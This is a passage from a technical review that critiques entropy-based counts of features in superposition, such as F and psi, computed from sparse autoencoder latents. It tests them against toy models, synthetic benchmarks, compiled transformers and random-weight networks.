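The second layer is also a counterexample to a property that Bereska and colleagues list in favour of entropy, that adding a feature always increases the count. Without the dominant feature, the other four have equal shares, so F is 4 and ψ is 2. Adding the dominant feature lowers F to 1.6, so by this measure the layer is no longer in superposition, even though it represents one more feature. Adding a fifth feature to four equally used ones lowers F whenever the fifth takes more than half of the total activation.

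When a feature with share p splits into s equally used latents and the total activation stays the same, F is multiplied by s^p. In the third layer, each split multiplies F by √3, and together they multiply it by 3. If a feature with 1% of the activation splits into ten latents, F rises by only 2.3%, but if a feature with half of the activation splits into 100, F becomes ten times as large. Because F weights latents by use, splitting a common feature raises it much more than splitting a rare one into the same number of latents.

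Latents for combinations of features also inflate F. For the pictures of ten shapes in ten colours, if all combinations are equally common, F is 20 when the SAE has one latent for each shape and each colour, and 100 when it has one for each combination. Bereska and colleagues also cite the property that the entropies of independent sets add up. But the exponentials of those entropies multiply, which gives 10 × 10 combinations, while a count of features should give 10 + 10.

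### Is an activation share a probability?

The argument that F is a number of neurons begins by treating the shares as probabilities. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so we can put them into the entropy formula. Each share pᵢ is also the probability that a unit of activation drawn at random from the whole sample came from latent i.

On each input, a layer carries the strengths of several features at once rather than a single unit of activation, and the shares don't show which features were active together. Suppose the pentagon's five features turn on independently, each with the same probability. If that probability is 5%, specifying which features are on takes 1.4 bits per input, and if it is 50%, it takes 5 bits. With one correct latent per feature, the shares are 0.2 in both cases, so F is 5 and ψ is 2.5. Yet the pentagon with its ReLU decoder had a much lower error than the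 best orthogonal code at 5%, and a higher error at 50%. F doesn't measure sparsity, which is what makes superposition worthwhile in the toy model.

Bereska and colleagues also justify using total activation as the quantity to divide up. They argue that because the SAE's loss includes a penalty of λ for each unit of activation, the latents share a limited total, so a latent with a large activation must contribute a lot to the reconstruction. They support this with a formula in which the activation that minimises the loss equals 1/λ times the size of the dot product between the latent's direction and the part of h that the other latents leave unexplained.

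The formula doesn't follow from the loss. If r is the unexplained part and the latent has a direction d of length 1, the loss is ‖r − zd‖² + λz. Setting its derivative with respect to z to zero gives

z = d·r − λ/2,

or z = 0 if that is negative. The penalty subtracts a constant from each active latent. It doesn't divide by one.

This subtraction changes what the shares mean because it removes proportionally more from weak latents, whereas a common factor of 1/λ would cancel out of every share. Suppose five features have perpendicular directions and are on equally often, one at strength 1 and the others at 0.1. Their true strengths would give an F of 2.7. With λ = 0.1, the best activations are 0.95 and 0.05, which lowers F to 2.0. With λ = 0.2, the four weak latents are inactive and F is 1. F therefore depends on the penalty the researcher chose, even though the features and their directions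 are the same.

A latent's contribution to the reconstruction is also not proportional to its activation. Under the same loss, the latent reduces the squared error by (d·r)² − λ²/4, so doubling a strong activation removes about four times as much error. Because the SAE's reconstruction error is a sum of squares, the mean square in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* is closer to what a latent contributes. Bereska and colleagues reject mean squares as a measure of importance, fairly objecting that squares overweight outliers. They also object that squares break the link with reconstruction, but the reconstruction error is itself squared.

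### From entropy to a number of neurons

The next step uses Shannon's source coding theorem. If symbols are drawn independently from a distribution p, the smallest average number of bits per symbol needed to record them without loss is the entropy of p, with logarithms to base 2. Five equally likely symbols take 2.32 bits each. If one symbol has probability 0.9 and the other four have probability 0.025 each, the average is 0.67 bits.

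F is the size of an effective alphabet, where F = e^H and H is the distribution's entropy. In a long series of L draws, nearly all the probability falls on about F^L of the possible series, as if each draw came from an alphabet of F equally likely symbols. Bereska and colleagues instead describe Shannon's theorem as a result about channels, in which a distribution can be compressed without loss to e^H equal channels. But the theorem gives a number of bits, and converting that to a number of channels requires knowing how many bits each channel can carry.

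A neuron with 65,536 distinguishable values can carry 16 bits. Naming one of 10,000 equally likely latents takes 13.3 bits, so one of these neurons would be enough, whereas the measure would require 10,000. Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron whose values had unlimited precision could carry an unlimited number of messages.

We could rule out such tricks by requiring a code in which each symbol has its own neuron. The code then needs as many neurons as there are symbols. For the second layer, with its uneven shares, that is five neurons, whereas the entropy gives 1.6. The two numbers agree only when all the shares are equal, and then the entropy tells us no more than counting the symbols would.

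### Do fewer than F neurons have to lose information?

A decoder can sometimes recover features exactly from fewer than F dimensions, although Bereska and colleagues describe F as the limit of lossless compression and conclude that a layer with fewer than F neurons can't avoid interference. In the triangle from the first section, for example, F is 3 if the three features are equally common and never occur together, but the ReLU decoder recovers every strength exactly from two dimensions.

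Even one neuron can be enough. Suppose that five on/off features add 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 to its activation. A value of 5 can only mean that the first and third features are on, and the same holds for each of the 32 combinations. With equal use F is 5, and no information is lost. (The neuron does need 32 distinguishable values, and an SAE would be unable to find the five features, since one dimension has room for only two opposite directions.)

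Neither example is much like a language model, but sparse features allow the same thing on a larger scale. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the claim that activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, from the claim that a linear readout can recover those strengths. People often treat the two as one claim.

If we assume only the first claim, the sparse search from the second section can recover all the strengths exactly from a constant multiple of k ln(n/k) dimensions. The search chooses the list of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activations.

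Suppose there are n = 10,000 equally used features, with at most k = 20 active at a time. Then k ln(n/k) is about 124, so even if the constant factor were 10, a lossless code would need only about 1,240 neurons. F, which is supposed to give the number of neurons needed, is 10,000.

Linear readouts need the larger width mentioned earlier, which grows nearly as k². To show that this width is enough, Garg and colleagues choose directions of length 1 such that the overlap between any two is smaller than ε/k in absolute value. If at most k features are active, at strengths between −1 and 1, their total interference stays below ε.

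Random directions in about 3,100 dimensions meet this condition for a million features, with three active at a time and an ε of 0.4. If each feature is either on or off, comparing its readout with ½ then correctly determines which it is, for every permitted input. If the features are used equally, F is a million.

The saving disappears when many features are active at once. With 10,000 features, 20 of them active, and the same ε, the construction would need about 92,000 dimensions, far more than the 10,000 needed to give each feature its own. Adding a bias and an activation function to each readout doesn't help much, according to Garg and colleagues. The search for the smallest sum works in fewer dimensions because it solves for all the features together.

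Something close to the original claim holds if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. As the second section explained, a linear decoder then loses at least n − m times the variance of one feature. But this bound depends on n, not F. For example, an exact linear readout of the five independent features in the second layer needs five dimensions, even though F is 1.6.

F can't exceed the number of live latents, so if ψ is above 1, the SAE has more than m live latents and some of their directions must overlap. This overlap is in the SAE's dictionary and can occur even when the network's own features are perpendicular, as in the third layer. If ψ is below 1, the network's features may or may not outnumber its dimensions.

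### Comparing networks instead of reading counts

Bereska and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems in their list of assumptions. The measure assumes that latents match features one to one, that features combine by addition, that a latent's activation reflects its importance, and that each feature contributes independent information. They note that splitting raises F and merging lowers it. Latents that play no part in the network's computation also raise F, and the measure doesn't count features that the SAE misses.

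Bereska and colleagues expect the measure to work best when features are about equally important, and to degrade when importance is extremely uneven. Importance seems to be this uneven in language models. In Pythia-70M, a small model from the same family as Pythia-410M, they found that the importance of latents followed a power law, with a few latents much more active than the rest.

They therefore advise using F to compare networks, with identical SAE settings, rather than as a literal count. This removes some of the error. If every feature in both networks splits into three equally used latents, both values of F triple and their ratio stays correct. However, identical settings don't ensure identical splitting, because the SAE splits features according to their frequency and context, which may differ between the networks.

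A ratio can also change when the number of features doesn't. Suppose a network uses five features equally, and further training makes one of them four times as strong. That feature's share becomes 0.5, the other four have 0.125 each, and F falls from 5 to 4. Losing one feature would produce the same fall. Reporting the number of live latents alongside F would distinguish these cases, since it is 5 in the first and 4 in the second, although that number has its own faults.

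Bereska and colleagues suggest that future work look at which latents occur together, reasoning that latents that always do so are probably pieces of one feature. This could identify some duplicates, but it would miss the kind of splitting in the third layer, where the three latents for a feature fire in different contexts and so never occur together. They also propose training dictionaries at several scales and counting only the features that separate from one another as the scale changes. This method would still depend on whether separation in the dictionary reflects a distinction that the network makes.

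### Which number is m?

Even if we knew F exactly, we would still have to divide it by the number of neurons in the layer, which can mean several things. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. One part of the layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), expands this list into a larger set of hidden neurons, applies an activation function to each, and maps the result back to the width of the residual stream.

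Bereska and colleagues report a peak of about 10,000 effective features for one MLP in Pythia-70M and describe this as 20 times the number of neurons. The SAE they used was trained on the MLP's output, which has 512 coordinates, like the residual stream, so the 20 comes from dividing by 512. These coordinates have no activation function of their own. Each MLP has 2,048 hidden neurons, and dividing by that number would give about 5.

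For an SAE trained on the output, F should be divided by 512, the dimension of the space in which the SAE's latents have directions. The result does not show that each hidden neuron carries 20 features. Dividing F by 2,048 wouldn't show how many features each hidden neuron carries either, because an SAE trained on the hidden neurons might find different latents.

Even in a simple case, ψ can differ greatly between the hidden neurons and the output. Suppose each of the 2,048 hidden neurons represents one feature and all are used equally. An ideal SAE trained on the hidden neurons gives F = 2,048 and ψ = 1, which means no features are in superposition there. The map to the output then compresses these features into 512 dimensions. If an SAE trained on the output still finds one latent per feature, again with equal use, ψ is 4, or four features per dimension.

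The one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied also had 512 coordinates, but these were hidden neurons. Its ratio of 7.7 live latents per neuron therefore describes a different part of an MLP than the ratio of 20 effective features per dimension in Pythia-70M. The two ratios also have different numerators.

Image networks present a similar choice. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in an image and produces one number per filter, or channel, at each position. Bereska and colleagues train the SAE on each position's channel values as a separate sample, so m is the number of channels. An edge detector that fires all over an image therefore counts as one feature.

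In ψ = F/m, F and m have to describe the same list of numbers. If a layer has 16 channels at 28 × 28 positions and F is 40, ψ is 40/16 = 2.5. Treating the channel values at all positions as a single list would make m 12,544, and dividing the same F by that would give 0.003. But an SAE trained on the whole list could have separate latents for the same edge in different places, and so a much larger F.

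Unused dimensions can also affect ψ. If five equally used features form a pentagon in a plane within a ten-dimensional layer, and the activations are constant in the other eight dimensions, ψ is 0.5. Dividing by only the two dimensions in which the activations vary gives 2.5. The lower figure correctly reflects that the layer has more dimensions than features, but the features interfere with one another as much as they would in a two-dimensional layer.

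## How well do the measures track known feature counts?

Researchers can test a measure by generating activations from a list of features, calculating the measure without using the list, and comparing the result with the list. Most such tests check whether an SAE finds the right directions, and fewer check whether a measure gives the right number of features.

### An early search for the right dictionary size

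Sharkey, Braun and Millidge ran an early test of SAEs in 2022. They drew n = 512 random directions of length 1 in m = 256 dimensions and built each activation from about five of them, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were active more often than others. They trained SAEs on these activations and scored each one by its mean maximum cosine similarity,

(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(wᵢ, dⱼ),

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and dⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j. The score finds the closest latent to each true feature and averages the similarities, so 1 is perfect.

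When the number of latents, K, equalled the number of features, n, SAEs recovered the features well with penalties between about 0.03 and 0.3. Dictionaries up to eight times too large also recovered nearly all of them. But the recovery score counts only the latent closest to each feature, so a dictionary with 512 correct latents and 3,584 useless ones would score 1. A high score therefore doesn't show that K is right. Calculating the score also requires knowing the true feature directions.

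The researchers therefore tried three substitutes that don't need the list. The most successful was to look for dead latents. These almost never appeared when K was at most n, but began to appear when the dictionary or penalty was too large. Among the settings with no dead latents, the one with the largest dictionary and penalty had K = n and a penalty of 0.177.

This worked partly because the toy features were common. A typical feature was active on 1% of inputs. The researchers called a latent dead if it stayed off for 500 batches of 256 inputs, and a latent that matched a typical feature would fire about 1,250 times in that period. Latents for much rarer features could look dead, as they can in language models.

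The second substitute was to plot the reconstruction error and the penalty term against the penalty's strength. Both curves had a flat stretch where the SAE recovered the features well. This helped the researchers choose the strength, but they found it harder to read the right dictionary size from the plots. Larger dictionaries also needed stronger penalties, partly because the loss averages the penalty over the latents, so doubling the number of latents, K, halves the penalty on each unit of activation.

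The third method compared each dictionary with larger ones. Agreement was expected to peak when the smaller dictionary had the right size, because there are many incorrect dictionaries but only one correct one. In the toy data, agreement did peak at the right size.

None of the three gave a clear answer for a real network. The researchers trained SAEs on the MLP neurons of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters:

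- No latents died, even with K = 102,400.
- The loss plots had no clear peak. They did show a sharp drop near K = 1,024, but that is also the number of neurons, and a smaller dictionary can't span the space.
- The similarity between dictionaries of different sizes never rose above about 0.4.

The researchers suggested, with strong caveats, that the model might have more than 400 features per dimension. They divided an estimated 102,400 features by the 256 dimensions of the residual stream. Dividing by the 1,024 neurons on which they trained the SAEs gives 100. Both figures assume that live latents are features, which the low similarity between dictionaries gives reason to doubt. The possible causes they listed for the mismatch included noisy data and too little training, and they planned to change the toy data until it looked more like the real data.

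### The entropy measure on 100 toy models

Bereska and colleagues tested ψ, the measure based on the entropy of latent activations, on 100 toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues. Each model compresses 20 features into five neurons. Each feature is 30% less important than the one before it, and sparsity ranges from 0.001 to 0.999 across the models. For each model, the researchers collected 10,000 activations, trained an SAE with 40 latents and a penalty of 0.1, and calculated ψ.

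They compared these values with reference values from the toy model's weight matrix, W. They first applied the entropy formula and the Frobenius count, ‖W‖²/m, directly to W, and reported a correlation of r = 0.99 for each. When they applied both to the SAEs, the entropy measure still correlated with the reference values at r = 0.94, but the Frobenius count gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 where 1 to 4 was expected.

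The reference values are therefore not a separate count of the features a decoder can recover. The 0.99 shows that two formulas agree with the pattern in the matrix they are both calculated from. The 0.94 is more informative because it shows that much of this pattern can be recovered from the activations alone. But the weights mainly show which features the network represents. In the pentagon example, the same five directions can be readable or unreadable depending on how often the features are active.

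The test also avoids the main weakness of F, its dependence on how evenly a layer uses its features. Within each toy model, every feature has the same sparsity and range of strengths. Importance affects which features the network stores, but not how often each one is active. The represented features therefore have roughly similar total activations, so F is close to a plain count of them.

Another limitation is that all 100 models have the same n, m and importances. They differ mainly in sparsity, which determines how many features they represent. A score that responded only to sparsity could therefore still correlate well with the reference values. A stricter test would keep sparsity fixed and change n.

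Even a correlation of 0.94 allows substantial errors. If the reference values were spread evenly between 1 and 4, the best straight-line correction would still leave a typical error of about 0.3 features per dimension, or 1.5 features in a layer with five neurons. This correction would also be unavailable for a real network, because fitting it requires the true values.

### A high correlation with the wrong count

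A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, which can have any positive slope and any intercept. A measure can therefore correlate almost perfectly with the number of features and still give the wrong number every time.

Two hypothetical cases each involve four layers, with 1,000 neurons and between 1,000 and 4,000 features per layer. In the first, all features are equally active, but the SAE splits each into three equally used latents. In the second, the SAE has exactly one correct latent per feature, but each feature's total activation is inversely proportional to its rank, as word frequency roughly is in English. The second most active feature has half the total activation of the most active one, the third most active has one third, and so on.

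| Layer | True features per dimension | ψ if each feature splits into three | ψ if activation falls as 1/rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 3 | 0.18 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 0.28 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 0.36 |
| D | 4 | 12 | 0.42 |
| Correlation with the true values | | 1.00 | 0.997 |

With splitting, every value is three times too high. With unequal activation, every value is below 1, so a researcher using the proposed rule would conclude that no layer is in superposition, although three have more features than neurons. Both correlations are higher than the 0.94 in the toy test.

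Comparing networks, as Bereska and colleagues advise, gives the right ratio in the splitting column, where layer D has four times as many features as layer A and four times the ψ. In the last column, D's ψ is only about 2.4 times A's, even though both dictionaries are perfect. A correlation of 0.997 therefore doesn't guarantee accurate ratios either. Reporting the average error, or the slope and intercept of the fitted line, would reveal such problems.

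Milder inequality in activation lowers ψ much less. If 16,384 features share 768 dimensions and each has one correct latent, ψ is 21.3 when all features are equally active, 16.1 when activation falls as 1/√rank, and 1.3 when it falls as 1/rank.

### What happens when the SAE settings change

Bereska and colleagues repeated the toy test with penalties from 0.001 to 10, toy models with 8 to 32 inputs, and dictionaries with 2 to 32 times as many latents as neurons. The correlation stayed high for most settings, but fell when the penalty was strong enough to suppress features, the dictionary was too small for the features, or a very large dictionary allowed splitting. A stable correlation doesn't imply a stable count, because the correlation would stay the same if doubling K doubled every value of F. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that changing the settings shifts all the counts.

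Bereska and colleagues attribute the failure of the Frobenius count on SAE weights to the penalty, which changes the weights. But their SAEs use the same matrix to encode and decode, so a latent without a bias reproduces a single feature accurately only if its direction has a squared length near 1. An SAE that reconstructs all five dimensions should then score roughly 1 or more, not 0.1 to 0.7. Positive biases or poor reconstruction could explain the low values. Dividing by the 40 latents instead of the five neurons could also explain them, since it would turn a range of 1 to 4 into 0.125 to 0.5, but it wouldn't explain why the relationship was also nonlinear.

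Bereska and colleagues used the sparse parity task to test whether F keeps growing with the dictionary. The network receives 12 bits in three groups of four, plus three inputs that select a group, and must report whether the selected group contains an odd number of ones. The researchers trained networks with 64 hidden neurons, then trained SAEs with half to 16 times as many latents as neurons. With penalties of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept growing over the whole range, which they attribute to feature splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely.

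Bereska and colleagues say that the task limits the number of meaningful features, but it doesn't determine that number. If s is the number of ones in the selected group, a network can compute the answer as

s − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) − 2ReLU(s − 3).

This takes four neurons per group, or 12 in all. A list of features that describes the task correctly could therefore have 12 entries (one for each of these neurons), 15 (one for each input), or 48 (one for each four-bit pattern in each group). A plateau in F means that the result no longer depends on K, but we can't check whether it is the right number.

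The threshold of 0.1 also doesn't carry over to other networks. If we multiply the activations by ten, the squared error grows 100-fold but the penalty term only tenfold, so a coefficient of 0.1 has the effect that 0.01 had before. Without a common scale for the activations, the same coefficient could give a plateau in one network and unlimited growth in another. Choosing the coefficient by looking for a plateau can also mislead, because an SAE whose features are all suppressed gives a flat curve too.

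### Compiled programs

Bereska and colleagues also used Tracr, which turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the structure of the computation is known. They compiled one program that reverses a sequence of up to five digits and another that sorts it, then compressed the resulting networks into fewer and fewer dimensions. They hoped to create known levels of superposition and check ψ against them.

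The compiled reversal network had 45 dimensions, but F was only about 12, so ψ started near 0.3. As the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, ψ rose to 1 and stayed there, because further compression reduced F along with the number of dimensions. Eventually the network stopped giving correct answers. Sorting followed the same pattern, with F at about 10. Transformers trained from scratch on the two tasks gave the same values of F as the compiled ones.

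They attribute this to a lack of sparsity. Reversing a sequence uses most of the same features on every input, so overlapping directions would cause constant interference. They call the result "indirect evidence" that ψ reflects a real limit on capacity.

The collapse in accuracy is a check that doesn't depend on the SAE. If the network needs about 12 dimensions, it should fail with fewer, and it does. But this supports F as an estimate of the dimensions needed when features don't share them, a case where the rank of the activations could also help. Values of ψ above 1, which it was designed for, never occurred. We also have no independent count of 12 features. The number known from the compiler is 45, and Bereska and colleagues interpret the difference as redundancy in the compiled network. They may well be right, but an undercount would give the same result.

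### Counting the features active on one input

The average number of features active at once may be easier to estimate than the total number. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tried to estimate this average with sparse coding, which finds a dictionary and a sparse set of strengths without using an SAE's encoder. They generated activations from 1,024 random directions in 256 dimensions, with an average of *a* features active per input, and used a dictionary of 2,048 directions.

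The obvious estimate, the average number of nonzero strengths, was too high. Two other estimates worked better. One divides the average sum of the strengths by the average largest strength. If three features are active at strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the result is 2. The other, the normalized loss, is similar but adds a term for the part of the activations the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Active features had strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Deng and colleagues treated half the number of active features, a/2, as the correct answer. Both estimates followed it closely up to about 20 and then levelled off.

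An estimate of 10 could mean ten features at full strength or about 20 with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. Because the estimates level off, an estimate near 20 may also come from a layer with many more active features.

When Deng and colleagues doubled the size of the dictionary, the estimates changed little and remained accurate up to about 16 active features. When they doubled the number of true features to 2,048, the estimates were accurate up to about 32. A measure of active features should behave this way, but this also means that it can't be used to find n, the total number of features. If 20 features are active on an average input, there are 2,000 features in total if each is active on 1% of inputs, but 200,000 if each is active on 0.01%.

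Deng and colleagues then applied the normalized loss to real models. The loss for the token embeddings of BERT, TinyStories and GPT-family models was well below its value for random Gaussian data and within the range where it had been accurate on synthetic data. It rose with embedding width, but more slowly than the width itself. In four BERT models, the first and last layers were the sparsest.

These results support the idea that activations are sparse sums of directions, but treating the values as counts assumes it is true. Deng and colleagues also decomposed each BERT model's activations with a different penalty, so comparing layers within one model is safer than comparing models.

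### Sixteen thousand known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a much larger and less tidy test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The features' target frequencies range from 0.05% to 40% of inputs, and an average of 34 are active on each input. Most features belong to a hierarchy, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and never together with another breed. The features also have random correlations.

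Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents and treated each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best type reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained with the right answers for the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.974, so the activations contain enough information to detect these features more accurately than the SAEs do.

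Even the best SAEs make mistakes here, although the features are linear directions by design, as the theory behind SAEs assumes. This matters for every measure that starts from an SAE's latents. The results also show that we can't identify the most accurate dictionary by how well it reconstructs the activations. Nested dictionaries had the most accurate latents but relatively poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, gave the best reconstruction, but its latents matched the true features poorly.

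When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, the number of features per dimension rose from about 11 to 64. The matching pursuit SAE then explained more of the variance, but its latents matched the features less well. It seems to have exploited accidental overlaps between directions. Judged by reconstruction alone, the SAE would have appeared to improve.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the quality of latents and don't test any estimate of the number of features. Their recommended set-up would also make such a test difficult, because the dictionary is deliberately smaller than the list of features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data with an artificial "perfect oracle", whose 4,096 latents have exactly the directions and activations of the first 4,096 features. The other three quarters of the features have no latent,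 so even for this oracle ψ can't exceed 4,096/768, or 5.3, while the true number of features per dimension is 21.3.

A hierarchy can make F too low even when the dictionary is complete. One tree in the benchmark's design has 85 features: a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. Suppose that one feature at each level is active whenever the root is, always at strength 1, and that features at the same level are equally common. Each level then has a quarter of the total activation, and F is 4^2.5 = 32, less than half the true number. If absorption removes the general latents and leaves only the 64 most specific ones, F rises to 64, which is closer to 85 even though the dictionary has lost 21 features.

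### Recovering features when their number is given

Some of the clearest recent successes with SAEs come from comparisons between networks. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) asked why two networks can represent the same features and still look different. They considered two layers, each with m dimensions, that represent the same n uncorrelated features in different random directions. They showed that common similarity measures based on activations give a value of roughly m/(m + n) for such layers. With 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, the similarity is only 0.2, even though both layers represent the same features.

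They then trained SAEs on each layer separately, without using the true features. There were 1,024 features, with 32 or 64 active at a time. When the layer was wide enough for recovery to be possible in theory, the latents restored most of the lost similarity. With 32 active features, the theoretical threshold they used is 32 × ln(1,024/32), or about 111 dimensions. At that width, one layer's activations can explain only about 11% of the variance in the other's if the directions are random.

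However, the researchers gave each SAE exactly 1,024 latents and the correct number of active features. The experiment therefore shows that an SAE can recover useful information when given the right count, but it doesn't show that an SAE can find that count. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the SAE found the right features. The score measures how well a linear regression on one layer's latents predicts the other layer's activations, and the regression would work equally well if we replaced two latents with their sum and difference.

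If two networks have the same features and we know m, we can also estimate n by measuring their similarity and solving the similarity formula for n. With m = 256 and a similarity of 0.2, this gives 1,024 features. But if the networks share only half of their features, the expected similarity is halved, and a value of 0.2 implies only 384 features in each. Without a list of features, we don't know how many the networks share.

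Liu, Issa and colleagues found that this confusion can reverse a ranking. For example, the same formula gives a similarity of 0.20 for two layers of 256 dimensions that share all of their 1,000 features, but 0.24 for two layers of 512 dimensions that share only 700 of their 1,000 features.

They also compared pretrained image models and found that SAE latents from one model usually predicted the other model's activations better than raw activations did. This is weaker evidence about superposition, because they trained each pair of SAEs jointly to reconstruct both models' activations from one shared set of latents, and that objective rewards latents that predict the other model.

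### What the toy tests leave out

The main synthetic tests differ in how closely they resemble real activations:

| Test | n | m | K | How often features are active | Relations between features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | 512 | 256 | Varied | Unequal | Correlated chances of being active |
| Bereska and colleagues, toy models | 20 | 5 | 40 | Equal | Independent |
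| Deng and colleagues | 1,024 | 256 | 2,048 | Equal | Independent |
| Liu, Issa and colleagues, SAE test | 1,024 | Varied | 1,024 | Equal | Nearly independent |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 4,096 | Very unequal | Correlations and a hierarchy |

Only one row has features with very unequal frequencies and a hierarchy, and its test doesn't check a feature count. In the row for ψ, the features are independent and equally frequent, which is the easiest case for an entropy measure.

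Correlations between features affect F only through the SAE, which may merge features that occur together. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, their SAEs explained more of the variance but detected individual features slightly less well. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) follows the design of Sharkey, Braun and Millidge but divides the features into groups, and each input contains features from only one group. A researcher could use this setup to study the effect of correlations simply by keeping n fixed, changing the size of the groups, and checking whether the estimated count changes.

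None of the tests in the table includes curved features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave these for future work and warn that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to model. They also don't know how many features or how much correlation a realistic test should have. They estimate that their 16,384 features overlap about as much as a billion would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

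The choice of K may be the largest difference between these tests and real use. Apart from the deliberate variations, every dictionary in the table has between 0.25 and 2 times as many latents as there are features. The researchers could choose such sizes because they knew n. If a layer of a language model had 100 million features, an SAE with 65,000 latents would have about one latent for every 1,500 features.

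## Do the measures respond to learned structure or to anything at all?

The synthetic tests in the previous section all used activations that contained features. A measure of superposition also needs a test on activations that contain none. If it gives several features per dimension for those activations, the same result on a trained network is no evidence that the network has learned features.

Ideally, the measure would give zero for pure noise, but ψ can't be zero because F is always at least 1. We could also describe noise in m dimensions as m independent coordinates, one per dimension, so a ψ of 1 or less is acceptable. Anything above 1 is a false positive for superposition.

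### What ψ gives for pure noise

Suppose each of a layer's m activations is an independent Gaussian random number with the same variance. Rotating this noise doesn't change its distribution, so no direction is special. A researcher trains an SAE on it with K = 4m latents. If the SAE uses all of them equally, F takes its maximum value, K, so

F = 4m, ψ = 4.

With K = 16m, ψ would be 16. The result depends only on the size of the dictionary.

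The symmetry of the noise makes equal use plausible but doesn't guarantee it. An SAE could also rebuild the noise perfectly with 2m latents, one for the positive half of each axis and one for the negative, which would make ψ equal to 2. Alternatively, all 4m latents might be active to different degrees. If the logarithms of their total activations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then F = K × e^(−σ²/2). With σ = 1, ψ is 2.4. ψ would fall to 1 only if σ were about 1.7, and many latents would then have over five times the total activation of the median latent.

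Subtracting the result for noise from the result for a network wouldn't fix this. Noise can give nearly the highest possible F, while the uneven use of real features lowers it. A trained network with thousands of features could therefore have a lower ψ than noise with no features.

An SAE does need more latents to describe noise than to describe sparse features. With 2,048 random directions in 512 dimensions, the direction closest to a given noise vector has an overlap of about 0.17 with it, by the formula for random overlaps given earlier. A latent with that direction explains about 3% of the vector's squared length. If an activation contains a single feature and the SAE has a latent for that feature, that latent explains all of the activation.

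Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the design of Sharkey, Braun and Millidge to generate activations with known features, and they also generated Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs needed much less activation on the feature data than on the noise to explain the same amount of variance. The researchers reported this trade-off between activation and explained variance rather than F.

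They then passed both datasets through a small two-layer network with random weights and trained new SAEs on its outputs. Most of the difference disappeared. A random network can apparently make even noise look sparse, so sparse activations alone don't show that a network has learned anything.

### Networks with random weights

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, but its input is still text, and text has structure. If a layer's activations are the sum x₁w₁ + … + xₙwₙ, multiplying them by a random matrix A gives

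x₁Aw₁ + … + xₙAwₙ.

The features and their strengths are the same, and only their directions have changed. Heap and colleagues use this argument to explain how random networks can preserve superposition already in their input.

The inherited amount could be large. For example, a random network might have 512 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each with its own random direction. If an SAE finds one latent per token, every latent fires at the same strength, and the i-th most common token appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i, then F is about 1,900 and ψ is about 3.8. The result is correct, because the layer does represent more tokens than it has dimensions, but none of this superposition comes from training.

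The main experiment of Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs with K = 64m and 32 active latents on several versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each trained matrix;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
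- the trained model with fresh Gaussian noise in place of the embedding at every token.

A language model wrote a short explanation of each of 100 latents per SAE, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text had activated the latent. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, while those for the noise version were close to chance.

These scores don't measure whether a latent reflects something the network learned. A latent in one random network fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". That pattern is easy to explain and predict, but it requires only that the network represent the same token similarly each time. In the trained model, by contrast, one latent responded to several words in phrases about economic development.

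Other scores do separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens, which is low if the latent fires on only one or two. (F uses the entropy across latents instead.) This entropy rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. The noise version also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. But only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

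The result also depends on the model and the task. In the smallest Pythia models, explanation scores were lower for random networks than for trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between the two in a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike many language concepts, may not be sparse in the input.

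Similar scores can therefore mean that both networks carry structure from the input, or that the score is too weak to detect a real difference. Heap and colleagues also used toy models to study where the structure in random networks comes from. They found some evidence that random weights preserve superposition already in the input and some that they amplify or introduce it, but left open which matters more. They don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

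### SAEs with random directions

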